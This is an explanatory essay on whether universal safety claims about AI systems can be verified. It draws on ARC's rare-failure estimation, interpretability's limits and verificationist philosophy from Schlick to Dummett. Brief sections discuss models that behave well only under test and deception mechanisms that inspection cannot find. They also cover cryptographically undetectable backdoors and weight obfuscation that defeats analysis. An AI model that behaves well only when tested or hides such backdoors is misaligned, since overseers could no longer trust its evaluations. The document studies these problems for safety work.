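Sometimes there are good reasons to believe a claim that nobody can prove. One example is the claim that the program that calls delete_file only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture will never call it. One million can be split into two whole numbers in 500,000 ways, and about one in 13.8 numbers of that size is prime. If one number being prime didn't affect the other's chance of being prime, about 2,600 of these pairs would consist of two primes. But if one number is an odd prime, the other is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. This raises the estimate to about 5,200, and the true number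 is 5,402. Larger even numbers tend to have more such pairs, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if one of them had none.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. The person making the argument assumes that quantities are independent, or makes a similar simplification, until somebody points out a reason to think otherwise. ARC wants to use such arguments to estimate how often a network will do something catastrophic, even if nobody has seen it happen.

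ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three rates separately. The one-in-10¹⁸ figure depends on independence, though, and the same assumption failed badly in Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs.

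ARC's estimators also differ from ordinary statistics in how they use test results. Suppose a heuristic argument gives an average output of 0 for a network with 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A statistician would estimate the average as 1, but ARC's estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because the argument includes no structural reason for the network to behave similarly on the other inputs. This is useful against a model that behaves well only during tests, since good behaviour on tested inputs doesn't improve the estimate for the rest.

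The networks f and g show how a heuristic argument can improve and how it can fail. Suppose x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and we want to estimate from the parameters how often f outputs less than 0.4. The mean output is 1.25. If we treat ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1) as independent, we get a variance of 0.1875, and a normal distribution with this mean and variance gives a failure rate of 2.5 percent. But both terms depend on x. Accounting for this reduces the variance to a ninth of that value and the estimated failure rate to about 2 in a billion, compared with a true rate of zero.

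For g, the same method with the correct mean and variance gives a failure rate of about 1 in 70 million, but g actually fails on about 1 input in 900. The estimate is almost 80,000 times too low because a normal distribution poorly describes a function with a deep, narrow notch. To correct it, somebody has to notice that three of g's ReLUs switch on within 0.002 of each other.

ARC's working assumption is that whenever a heuristic estimate is wrong, there is a structural reason that would correct it. ARC also makes a stronger conjecture, the matching sampling principle. In its basic form, the conjecture is that every type of network has an estimator and, for every setting of the parameters, an explanation that lets the estimator do at least as well as random sampling in the same time. The explanation is no longer than roughly the parameters themselves, but people may find it as hard to understand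 as the network. Even if the conjecture is true, nothing in an estimate like the one for g shows that a reason is missing.

### Experiments with rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested some of these ideas on small transformers. They estimated how often a transformer would choose particular tokens that it chose on only one in 100,000 to one in a billion random inputs. They measured the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would usually find no cases.

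Some of ARC's methods search for inputs that produce the token. Another method can work without finding any. It splits each sample of the transformer's internal activity into two parts and treats the parts as independent, so every first part can be combined with every second part, and a hundred samples give 10,000 combinations. The search methods were more accurate overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But ARC is more interested in methods that don't depend on a search, because the most worrying failures may be impossible to find by searching.

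*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* later found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found nothing and so estimated a probability of zero. The method that recombines samples gave estimates that were too high, because its two parts are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. Suppose the pair (a, b) is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Then a and b are uncorrelated and never add up to 2. But recombining them produces (1, 1) once in 16 combinations, so the method assigns a probability of about 6 percent to an event that never happens. The paper's own method approaches the rare event in stages and is less biased, but it also relies on a simplified distribution of internal activity.

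*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses no samples, for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks without attention. The method resembles interval arithmetic, but it passes a description of a probability distribution through the network instead of a range. The description includes means, variances and further statistics that measure how far the distribution is from normal. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

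However, these networks had random parameters. A random network is very unlikely to contain anything like the notch in g, but training or a malicious person could put one there. A researcher at ARC acknowledges that the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and giving it to an estimator. The plan also needs a mathematical definition of good outputs and a way to handle realistic inputs.

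### What inspection can miss

Most interpretability research describes part of a network rather than proving a property or estimating a failure rate, and researchers don't agree on what such a description has to contain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that the field also needs stricter rules for inferring a network's mechanism from what researchers observe inside it.

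Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deception. This is a serious problem for safety claims, which are usually claims that something is absent. Finding a mechanism for deceiving users is important, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out, because it may be in a part of the network that researchers can't yet read. An incomplete account of the network can still be useful evidence alongside tests, especially if the researchers have shown that their methods find deception in models trained to deceive. But it can't support a universal claim unless someone also bounds what the unexplained parts can do, as Gross and colleagues did for their small transformers.

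Sabotage is even harder to detect. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some deliberately planted faults cannot feasibly be detected even with full access to the model. Most cryptographers also believe that programs can be scrambled so that, given two programs of equal length that compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which one was scrambled. The researcher at ARC says that ordinary analysis of a model's mechanism would be hopeless in the worst case if someone scrambled its weights this way.

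ARC therefore wants to record a network's structure while training creates it, instead of trying to recover it afterwards. A company could do this for its own models, but a customer who receives only the finished parameters could not.

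## The verifiability criterion of meaning and its application to universal claims

A customer who receives only a model's finished parameters may have no way to establish that the model never behaves in some harmful way. The philosophers of the Vienna Circle would have asked whether that claim is meaningful. They answered such questions with the verifiability criterion of meaning, which went through several versions between about 1930 and 1950, largely because universal claims repeatedly posed problems for it.

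### What Schlick and Ayer required

Moritz Schlick (1936), the philosopher around whom the Circle had formed, stated the rule in *Meaning and Verification* as "The meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification." He argued that explaining a sentence means describing the circumstances in which it would be true and those in which it would be false, and that anyone who can do this already knows how to check it. He imagines a friend who asks to be taken to a country where the sky is three times as blue as in England. The request has no meaning until the friend says what would count as "three times as blue".

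A. J. Ayer, an English philosopher who had attended the Circle's meetings, popularised the verifiability criterion in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). In the introduction to his anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959), he explains that the Circle recognised two classes of meaningful statements. Those of logic and mathematics are analytic, meaning that their truth depends only on the meanings of their terms. Every other meaningful statement must be testable by experience. A sentence in neither class may express a mood, but it states nothing true or false.

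The verifiability criterion was aimed mainly at metaphysics. The University of Notre Dame's *Verificationism* (2011), a course handout, quotes Ayer's example: "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". "The Absolute" was some philosophers' name for reality as a whole, and Ayer could think of no observation that would show whether it evolves. Carl Hempel's *Problems and Changes in the Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (1950) adds examples from borderline science, such as theories of a "vital force" in living things that no conceivable evidence could test.

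Neither Schlick nor Ayer required anyone to have actually verified a claim for it to be meaningful. In 1936 nobody could see the far side of the moon, but Ayer knew which observations would show whether it had mountains, so the claim that it did was verifiable in principle, though not in practice. Schlick used the same example and went further, saying that the claim would be meaningful even if the laws of nature made a journey there impossible. He allowed methods of verification that would work only if light travelled faster than it does.

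On this view, a safety claim can be meaningful even if it is extremely hard to check. Nobody could try every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens on the chatbot that holds a password, but it is easy to describe what the results would be if none of the prompts revealed the password.

### Two claims about the robot

The claim that f(x) is at least 0.4 for every x from 0 to 1 follows from the definition of f by arithmetic, so the Circle would have called it analytic. The claim that g meets the same specification contradicts the definition of g, and Hempel counts self-contradictory sentences as meaningful too. Neither claim has to be testable by experience to be meaningful, even though both cover infinitely many numbers.

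Some mathematicians made stricter demands on mathematics. Carnap reports that Hermann Weyl did not consider a bare statement that something exists a proper judgment, and compared it to a description of hidden treasure that leaves out the location. By that standard, "g violates its specification somewhere" is not a proper judgment until somebody names an input where it does, such as 0.701. Michael Dummett later developed a theory of meaning from similar concerns.

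Suppose a company builds robots that run f and intends to keep building them indefinitely. A run counts as unsafe if the robot comes within 0.4 metres of a person. The claim "every run is safe" depends on sensors, motors and people's behaviour as well as on f, so it is empirical and the criterion applies to it.

If the claim covered only the first 10,000 runs, it would be a conjunction of 10,000 claims, which observers could check one by one. But the claim covers an unlimited number of runs, so observers can never finish checking it.

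### Laws as reports and laws as rules

At first, several members of the Circle took "verify" to mean "establish conclusively". Uebel (2019), in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, quotes a 1929 conversation in which Ludwig Wittgenstein told Schlick that a proposition nobody could verify completely would signify nothing. But no number of safe runs can conclusively establish that every run is safe, just as no number of deaths can establish that all men are mortal.

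Carnap describes two ways of dealing with this. He had once adopted one of them himself, treating a law as a report of the cases observed so far. "Every run is safe" would then mean only that the recorded runs were safe, and the buyer of a new robot would learn nothing from it about the next run.

Schlick instead held that a law is an instruction for making assertions, not an assertion itself. "Every run is safe" would become something like "Whenever you come across a run of this robot, expect it to be safe." An instruction is neither true nor false, so nobody has to verify it. Carnap objected that scientists treat laws as sentences and combine them with other sentences using words like "if" and "or". For example, a hospital manager can say, "If every run is safe, we don't need a fence," but an instruction cannot follow "if".

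Schlick may have relaxed his position by 1936, when he wrote that life after death was a meaningful hypothesis even though nobody could establish it, or any other hypothesis, as absolutely true. Uebel considers it unclear whether Schlick ever gave up the strict requirement.

### Hempel's negation argument

Hempel showed that the strict requirement conflicts with elementary logic. He formulated it as follows: a non-analytic sentence has meaning if and only if it follows logically from some finite, consistent set of observation sentences. The observation sentences do not have to be true, because the question is only whether someone could write down a set that would be sufficient. Applied to the robot, his argument runs:

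1. "Some run is unsafe" follows from a single observation sentence, such as "On run 812 the robot came within 0.3 metres of a person." It is therefore meaningful.
2. "No run is unsafe" does not follow from any finite set of observation sentences, because there could always be an unsafe run outside the set. It is therefore not meaningful.
3. "No run is unsafe" is the negation of "Some run is unsafe".
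4. A meaningful sentence is true or false, and its negation is then false or true. The negation of a meaningful sentence is therefore meaningful too.
5. From steps 1, 3 and 4, "No run is unsafe" is meaningful, which contradicts step 2.

A defender of the criterion would have to reject step 3 or step 4. Hempel thought it absurd to change logic to save a criterion that had other faults. Applied to safety claims, the strict requirement would make a warning meaningful but the corresponding reassurance meaningless.

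Requiring conclusive refutation instead of conclusive verification reverses the problem. "No run is unsafe" becomes meaningful, because one unsafe run would refute it. Its negation, "Some run is unsafe", becomes meaningless, because no number of safe runs would refute it, and the same contradiction follows. This version also counts "Every run is safe and the Absolute is perfect" as meaningful, since one unsafe run would refute the whole sentence.

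A natural repair is to accept any sentence that finitely many observations could either prove or refute. A sentence and its negation then always get the same verdict. But some ordinary claims fail both tests:

| Claim | Could observations prove it? | Could observations refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some run is unsafe | Yes | No |
| No run is unsafe | No | Yes |
| Every safety filter lets some harmful prompt through | No | No |
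| In the long run, at most 0.3 percent of runs are unsafe | No | No |

The claim that every filter lets some harmful prompt through combines "every" with "some". If there is no limit to the number of filters, nobody can prove the claim by examining them all. To refute it, someone would have to find a filter that lets no harmful prompt through, and if prompts can be any length, that is also a claim about infinitely many cases. The Notre Dame handout makes the same point with "For every question, there is an answer."

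The last claim is similar to those that statistical tests support. Suppose 30 of the first 1,000 runs are unsafe. If the runs are independent and the failure rate is 0.3 percent, the chance of so many failures is less than one in a billion billion, so almost nobody would still believe the claim. But the result does not contradict the claim, because the long-run rate could still be as low as claimed.

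### Popper's different aim

Karl Popper had proposed falsifiability in 1934 to separate empirical science from other kinds of thought, not to separate meaningful statements from meaningless ones. As Carnap points out, Popper called bare existence claims non-empirical and metaphysical rather than meaningless. His criterion avoids Hempel's contradiction because it allows a scientific statement to have a negation that is meaningful but not scientific.

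Popper's rule still classifies some claims oddly. Ayer remarks that it lets one say there are no abominable snowmen, because finding one would refute this, but not that there are any, unless one names a place and a time. Similarly, if a chatbot accepts prompts of any length, a company's claim that no prompt will make it reveal the password is scientific, but a critic's claim that some prompt will is not. The critic can make the claim scientific by stating a maximum length or by producing the prompt.

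Popper also accepted that observations can neither verify nor falsify statements of probability, and that physics needs such statements. According to Carnap, Popper relied on methodological rules under which scientists treat these statements as if they could be falsified. For example, a statistician might agree in advance to reject any claim that makes the observed result less than 5 percent likely.

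### Ayer's weaker version and Church's objection

Ayer had already given up conclusive proof and refutation as requirements for meaning in 1936. He required only that some observation be relevant to whether a statement is true. More precisely, a sentence counts as factual if, together with some other premises, it entails an observation sentence that those premises do not entail on their own. "Every run is safe" passes this test. Together with the premise "The robot is now making run 813," it entails that the robot will stay at least 0.4 metres away from people on that run.

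However, Ayer put no limits on the other premises. "The Absolute is lazy" and "If the Absolute is lazy, this apple is red" together entail "This apple is red," which the second premise does not entail alone. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that the same construction works for any sentence.

In the second edition of 1946, Ayer therefore restricted the allowed premises, which excluded the one about the apple. He called a sentence directly verifiable if it is an observation sentence or if, together with observation sentences, it entails an observation sentence that they do not entail alone. An indirectly verifiable sentence does the same using premises that are analytic, directly verifiable, or already known to be indirectly verifiable. A sentence is meaningful if it is verifiable in either way.

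The logician Alonzo Church found a way around this restriction. His argument needs three observation sentences, none of which entails either of the others. Let them be "The light is on," "The door is open" and "The robot is moving." Let N be any sentence at all, such as "The Absolute is lazy." Now combine them into a sentence C:

Either the light is off and the door is open, or the robot is moving and the Absolute is not lazy.

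1. If the light is on, the first alternative in C is false, so the second must be true. C and "The light is on" therefore entail "The robot is moving." "The light is on" does not entail this alone, so C is directly verifiable.
2. If N is true, the second alternative is false, so the first must be true. N and C therefore entail "The door is open." If C does not entail this alone, N is indirectly verifiable.
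3. If C does entail "The door is open" alone, so does each of its alternatives, including "The robot is moving and the Absolute is not lazy." The negation of N, together with "The robot is moving," then entails "The door is open." Since "The robot is moving" does not entail this alone, the negation of N is directly verifiable.

For any statement N, either N or its negation is therefore meaningful. By step 4 of Hempel's argument, if one of them is meaningful, so is the other. Ayer's revised criterion thus counts "Every run is safe" as meaningful, but only because it counts every statement as meaningful.

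Hempel concluded that it was useless to keep looking for a test based on what individual sentences entail. He suggested asking instead whether a sentence can be translated into a language that contains only logical words such as "all" and "not", words for observable features, and words defined in terms of these. "The Absolute is perfect" has no such translation, but "Every run is safe" is easy to translate because people can observe robots and measure distances.

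Words for dispositions, such as "soluble" and "magnetic", are a problem for this version. A simple definition gives the wrong answer for things that nobody tests, such as the match that burnt up without ever touching water. The word "honest" has the same problem when applied to a chatbot. Following Carnap, Hempel considered partial definitions, which specify how to apply a word when a test takes place and leave other cases open.

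### Confirmation instead of verification

In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap addressed this problem by no longer requiring conclusive verification of any statement. Even "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" implies an endless series of predictions about what a closer look or a chemical test would show. He says people stop checking when the evidence is good enough for them, and that stopping is partly a decision. A universal law differs from a claim about a sheet of paper only in degree.

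Carnap calls a sentence confirmable if we know what observations would support it, and testable if we also know how to carry out an experiment that would support either it or its negation. "This robot keeps its distance from people during a major earthquake" is confirmable but not testable, since we know what we would have to see but can't arrange a major earthquake.

"Every run is safe" is confirmable because each safe run supports it to some degree. Claims that combine "every" with "some" are also confirmable, though less directly. For example, if several filters have each let a harmful prompt through, this supports the claim that every filter lets some harmful prompt through. Carnap saw no natural limit to how many times a meaningful sentence could alternate between "every" and "some".

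Carnap later tried to measure how strongly evidence supports a claim by defining degrees of confirmation as probabilities, but in his systems the probability of a law about infinitely many cases was always zero. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior opinion also gives a probability of zero that a robot will never fail, however long it has already run without failing.

If an observer initially gives "Every run is safe" a probability of zero, safe runs can never raise it. An engineer with reasons to give it a positive probability, such as a proof about f and tests of the sensors, can become more confident with each safe run. Whether experience can confirm a universal claim may therefore depend on what else people know about the system.

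### Evidence for many statements at once

Suppose a camera records the robot 0.3 metres from a visitor. The recording counts against "Every run is safe" only if the engineers also assume that the camera works. They could decide instead that the camera was miscalibrated. For this reason, Ayer argued that observations alone never conclusively refute a general statement.

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued more generally that we test statements against evidence together, so it is a mistake to ask which experiences would verify each one separately. Uebel notes that Hempel also came to think that whole theories, rather than single sentences, have empirical significance.

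This is a good objection to any criterion that tests sentences one at a time, but it does not make universal safety claims less meaningful. "Every run is safe," together with a theory of how the camera works, predicts what the camera will record. Quine himself was willing to call his view a "verification theory of meaning".

He also doubted that analytic and factual statements can be clearly distinguished, and the Circle's exemption for mathematics depended on that distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* notes that Quine still accepted truths of logic and truths that depend on explicitly adopted definitions. The definitions of f and ReLU are explicitly adopted, but the proof about f also uses arithmetic, and philosophers dispute whether arithmetic is only logic. Someone who agrees with Quine can still regard the claim about f as meaningful, since it belongs to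 a body of mathematics and science that people test as a whole.

### Does the criterion pass its own test?

Under the verifiability criterion, a non-analytic sentence is meaningful only if experience could verify it. The criterion itself does not seem true by definition, and it is hard to think of an observation that would verify it. If it is neither analytic nor verifiable, it is meaningless by its own standard. Ayer considers treating the criterion as a report of how people use the word "meaningful", but admits that the report would be false, because people call many metaphysical statements meaningful.

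Wittgenstein accepted a similar charge against his own book, the *Tractatus* (1921). He called its propositions senseless and compared them to a ladder that the reader throws away after climbing it. Ayer called this "a vain attempt to have it both ways", because nobody can maintain that a principle is true if it states nothing.

Carnap's better answer was that the criterion is a proposal. Anyone who builds a language for science has to decide which sentences it will contain, and that decision can be convenient or inconvenient but not true or false. The Circle used to say that "This stone is now thinking about Vienna" was meaningless. By 1937 Carnap preferred a language that includes the sentence and counts it as false. He did not think the old view had been wrong, but he said it was a mistake to state a decision as if it were a fact.

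This answers the charge, but it also makes the criterion much weaker. Carnap described four possible requirements for the language of science. Under the strictest, every non-analytic sentence must be completely testable, so nobody could state "Every run is safe" in that language. Carnap had no theoretical objection to a scientist who chose this requirement, but he thought it impractical. He was satisfied with the most liberal requirement, that every non-analytic sentence be confirmable.

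If Carnap is right, a person who calls a safety claim meaningless is recommending that people exclude it from a certain language, and has to explain how excluding it would help them. Others can reject the recommendation without making a factual mistake.

### Later defenders

Uebel argues that critics often confuse two doctrines. Schlick had a theory of what meaning is, whereas Carnap wanted a criterion for which sentences have factual meaning. A common objection is that people must understand a sentence before they can work out how to verify it. This is a problem mainly for Schlick, because Carnap could take the sentence's meaning for granted and then ask whether anyone could confirm it. Uebel thinks a modest version of Carnap's proposal is worth pursuing, and mentions work by James Justus and Sebastian Lutz that revives Carnap's later attempts at an exact criterion.

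Cheryl Misak, who wrote a history of verificationism, separates its basic idea, that something is wrong with a belief that has no connection to experience, from the Vienna Circle's version. The Circle added that the connection must be verifiability and that a belief without it is meaningless. Other philosophers have kept the basic idea without accepting both additions. Bas van Fraassen, for example, holds that statements about unobservable things such as electrons are true or false, but that accepting a scientific theory does not require believing them. Someone could similarly hold that a claim about a chatbot's hidden beliefs is meaningful but that engineers never need to accept it.

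*This Territory Does Not Exist*, a LessWrong post, defends a much stricter version of the criterion. It argues that a belief is meaningless unless it affects what a person expects to experience, and so even "This world really exists" is meaningless. The post replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who founded LessWrong, particularly to his essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible*.

Yudkowsky's example is a photon, a particle of light, travelling away from us. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually be so far away that no signal from it can ever reach us. Yudkowsky says we should believe that it still exists, because well-supported laws of physics imply this. Its vanishing would require an additional law, for which there is no evidence. The post's author replies that they do not think the photon vanishes either, but that "The photon exists"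 has no meaning beyond the predictions of the theory that mentions it.

Both claims about the robot pass this stricter test. The claim about f passes because the post exempts mathematics, and the claim that every run is safe passes because anyone who believes it expects not to see an unsafe run.

The claim about the photon fails the post's test, but it would have passed Schlick's, because he allowed verification that would require light to travel faster. It would probably have passed Carnap's too. Carnap discussed the claim that the stars would stay on their courses even if all minds disappeared from the universe. He argued that observation supports this claim because it supports the laws of celestial mechanics, which do not depend on whether anyone is alive. Yudkowsky's argument about the photon has the same form, so it is an objection to the post's version of verificationism but not to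 Carnap's.

Yudkowsky also imagines a spaceship that leaves to found a colony so far away that nobody on Earth can ever find out what happened to it. Suppose a learned model controls its life support. The claim "The model will keep the colonists alive after we lose contact" has no effect on what anyone on Earth should expect to experience, but the colonists could easily check it. That would be enough to make the claim meaningful for Schlick, because he did not require the speaker to do the checking. The post cannot easily give this answer, since it says that asking whether other people have inner experiences is incoherent. It admits that altruism is hard to justify on this view, though it says the view should recommend the same actions as common sense. But engineers choosing between two life-support models before the launch would want to know which was more likely to keep the colonists alive,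 and the post does not explain what that question would mean.

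## Dummett on meaning and statements that cannot be decided

Michael Dummett (1925–2011), an Oxford philosopher of language and mathematics, agreed with the Vienna Circle that a statement's meaning depends on what people could recognise as showing it to be true. He used this idea to draw a conclusion about logic rather than to find meaningless sentences. Some statements cover infinitely many cases, and nobody has a method for settling them. Dummett thought we are not entitled to assume that such a statement is either true or false, even though everyone understands it.

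Dummett's arguments matter for safety claims because they challenge an assumption behind the test for whether a claim is definite. The test involves imagining two people who know all the facts about a model. This assumes that there is a fact about every run of a program, even one that never ends.

### Proof in place of truth

Dummett started from intuitionism, an approach to mathematics that L. E. J. Brouwer founded in the early twentieth century. For an intuitionist, only a proof can make a mathematical statement true. Brouwer's student Arend Heyting explained the logical words by describing what counts as a proof of a sentence that contains them:

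- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of A, a proof of B, or a method certain to produce one of the two.
- A proof of "not A" is a method that would turn any proof of A into a contradiction.
- A proof of "for some x, F(x)" is a particular x with a proof of F(x), or a method certain to produce them.
- A proof of "for every x, F(x)" is a method that turns any x into a proof of F(x).

The algebraic proof that the robot's network f never outputs less than 1 on inputs from 0 to 1 is an example of the last clause. Anyone can work through its steps for any given x in that range, so it proves the claim for every such x in the intuitionist's sense.

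Nobody has such a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) used it as a test case on 4 December 2026, when it was still open. In September, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved the weaker statement that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. A prime has one prime factor, so Goldbach's conjecture implies the weaker statement. But 8 = 2·2·2 and 12 = 2·2·3 also qualify, so 20 = 8 + 12 satisfies the weaker statement without showing that 20 is the sum of two primes.

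Trying pairs of primes until two add up to a given even number is not a proof of the full conjecture, even if the conjecture is true. In that case the search would succeed for every even number, as it soon does for 20 with 3 + 17, and would turn each one into a proof that the number is a sum of two primes. But people must be able to recognise a proof as a proof, and nobody can show that this search always succeeds.

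According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*, a realist about numbers thinks Goldbach's conjecture might be true because each of the infinitely many even numbers greater than 2 happens to be a sum of two primes, even if no proof exists. Brouwer rejected this because he thought mathematicians construct numbers in their own minds. Dummett found that reason unconvincing, since it would make the meaning of a mathematical word private to each mathematician. He looked instead for a reason based on how people use language, which could also apply outside mathematics.

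### The manifestation argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) discusses the sentence "Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock." Almost certainly, nobody will ever find out whether he did. A realist, in Dummett's sense, holds that the sentence is true or false anyway, and that to understand it is to grasp its truth condition, which is what must have happened for it to be true. Dummett's main argument against this view runs:

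1. If the meaning of a sentence is its truth condition, then understanding the sentence consists in grasping that condition.
2. Whatever a speaker's understanding consists in must be able to show in how the speaker uses the sentence.
3. If a sentence has an effective procedure, a mechanical method that always ends with the right answer, speakers can show that they grasp its truth condition. They carry out the procedure and accept or reject the sentence accordingly.
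4. Some sentences have no effective procedure, and the realist's truth condition for them might hold without anyone being able to recognise it. Nothing a speaker does could then be a response to its holding.
5. A grasp of such a truth condition therefore cannot show in use.
6. By step 2, understanding these sentences does not consist in grasping such conditions, and by step 1, their meanings are not such conditions.

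Dummett supports the second step by comparing a statement to a chess piece, whose powers consist entirely in its role in the game. He says a statement's meaning is likewise its role as "an instrument of communication between individuals". If part of the meaning could stay hidden in one person's mind, two people might agree about every use of a sentence and still mean different things by it, and neither could ever discover this. It is hard to say how two speakers' meanings would differ if they agreed completely about what would justify asserting a sentence, so the second step doesn't have to rest on the behaviourist idea that minds are nothing but behaviour.

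Speakers can also state the truth condition, for example by saying that the sentence is true if air burst from Socrates' nose while he slept. Dummett replied that this shows understanding only if the speaker understands the words in the explanation. Explanations in words have to end somewhere, so some understanding must consist in a practical ability. Speakers can show that they know what would count as evidence, for example by treating a letter from the jailer complaining about the noise as relevant and a letter about the weather as irrelevant.

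A second argument concerns how children learn a language. They learn what sentences mean by watching competent speakers use them. These speakers can't detect whether Socrates sneezed either, so their use of the sentence can't reveal a link to that event. If the meaning depended on such a link, no child could learn it.

The learning argument is less convincing, because it assumes that children get all their meanings from other people's use of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence from developmental psychology that some concepts come before language, including some about situations the child cannot detect. It also points out that Quine agreed with Dummett that meaning is entirely public but concluded, as Dummett did not, that meaning is often indeterminate.

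### Recognising a proof and finding one

Dummett thought that the sentences about Goldbach and Socrates are meaningful and that people understand them through an ability to recognise evidence. They must be able to recognise a verification if shown one, but they do not need a method for finding one.

Mathematicians understood the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how prime numbers are distributed, for more than 160 years without knowing how to prove it. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released a proof on 20 November 2026, written in about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. By the next day, the organisations responsible for Lean had announced that the proof passed their checks.

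Nobody had read 17 million lines in a day, so programs did most of the recognising. People still have to make sure that the programs have checked the right statement. Karazoupis demonstrated this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. For every even number n from 6 upwards, it requires two odd primes p and q for which (p + q) − n equals zero. But Lean's subtraction for whole numbers turns any negative result into zero, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for every n, including 20, because 6 − 20 counts as zero. Six checking programs correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true as written. Dummett had in mind the kind of ability that lets someone who understands Goldbach's conjecture see that 3 + 3 is not 20 and that the proof is therefore not a proof of the conjecture.

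According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dummett saw realism as a series of separate disputes, so someone could reject it for arithmetic and accept it for the past. The intuitionist account is difficult to extend beyond mathematics because new information can overturn almost any evidence about the world, whereas a valid proof stays valid. Having good evidence for an ordinary factual statement therefore cannot be the same as the statement's being true.

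### Excluded middle

Bivalence is a principle about truth. The corresponding law of logic, excluded middle, allows anyone to assert "A or not-A" for any statement A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates what depends on this law with two imaginary mathematicians in 1928, Cass and Dora. Cass wants to show that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. She reasons that √2^√2 is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, it is itself an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives an example, because the result is √2², which is 2. Either way an example exists, though Cass doesn't know which of the two it is.

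Dora is an intuitionist and rejects the argument because Cass has not established either case. In 1934, Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider independently proved a theorem that implies √2^√2 is irrational. Dora objects only to the reasoning and could accept Cass's conclusion without their theorem, because √2 and log₂ 9 are both irrational and √2 raised to the power log₂ 9 is exactly 3.

Dora does not claim that √2^√2 is neither rational nor irrational. No intuitionist can deny "A or not-A" for any statement A, because that would require refuting A, and refuting A proves "not-A" and therefore "A or not-A". Where intuitionists have no method for settling A, they decline to assert excluded middle for A without denying it.

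### Wright on bivalence

Dummett often wrote as if accepting bivalence were what made someone a realist. In *Dummett and Revisionism* (1981), the philosopher Crispin Wright distinguished bivalence from evidence-transcendent truth, the idea that a statement could be true even if nobody could ever recognise that it was. He argued that neither idea implies the other.

Someone can believe that Goldbach's conjecture is true or false while admitting that we cannot guarantee that there is a proof or a counterexample. They accept evidence-transcendent truth only if they also think it possible that there is neither. An intuitionist does not accept that possibility, because showing that there was no counterexample would itself prove the conjecture, so nobody could ever establish that there was neither. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the intuitionist's doubts about bivalence by saying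 that, for all we know, there might be no proof and no counterexample, but on Wright's account intuitionists do not recognise that possibility.

Wright credits the philosopher John McDowell with the converse point, that a person can accept undetectable truths without accepting bivalence. For example, someone might think "Socrates was bald at thirty" could be true even though all the evidence is gone, but would be neither true nor false if his hair was just beginning to thin.

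People who give up evidence-transcendent truth might still have to give up excluded middle. On one account that Wright considers, a person may assert "A or B" only if their information justifies A, justifies B, or gives them a way to get information that would justify one of them. Wright's example is the claim that people will some day be able to travel at nearly the speed of light. Nothing we know justifies the claim or rules it out, and no procedure is sure to settle it. On this account, we therefore can't justifiably assert that such travel either will or won't be possible.

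However, Wright thought that an anti-realist, someone who rejects evidence-transcendent truth, could keep excluded middle in at least two ways. The first is to let "A or B" be true when neither part is. A colour halfway between red and orange is "red or orange", though it isn't clearly either. Dummett's example was Jones, who died without facing danger, so no evidence exists about whether he was brave. Suppose a statement about the past counts as true if it belongs to every detailed history that fits what we now know. Some of these histories include "Jones was brave" and others include "Jones was not brave", so neither statement is true. But every history includes one of them, so "Jones was brave or he was not" is true. This keeps excluded middle but gives up bivalence. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot whose only copy was deleted before anyone tested it.

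The second way is to treat excluded middle as a convention that helps to fix what "or" and "not" mean. Wright compares it to "3 feet = 1 yard". Someone who had learnt to use foot and yard rulers, but had never heard the definition, could see that 4 feet are not a yard but could not tell by measuring whether 3 feet are exactly a yard or 0.9981 yards. The definition makes what "foot" and "yard" mean more precise without contradicting their training, and excluded middle might do the same for "or" and "not". Wright concluded that nobody had yet shown that rejecting evidence-transcendent truth requires a change of logic.

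### Replies to the manifestation argument

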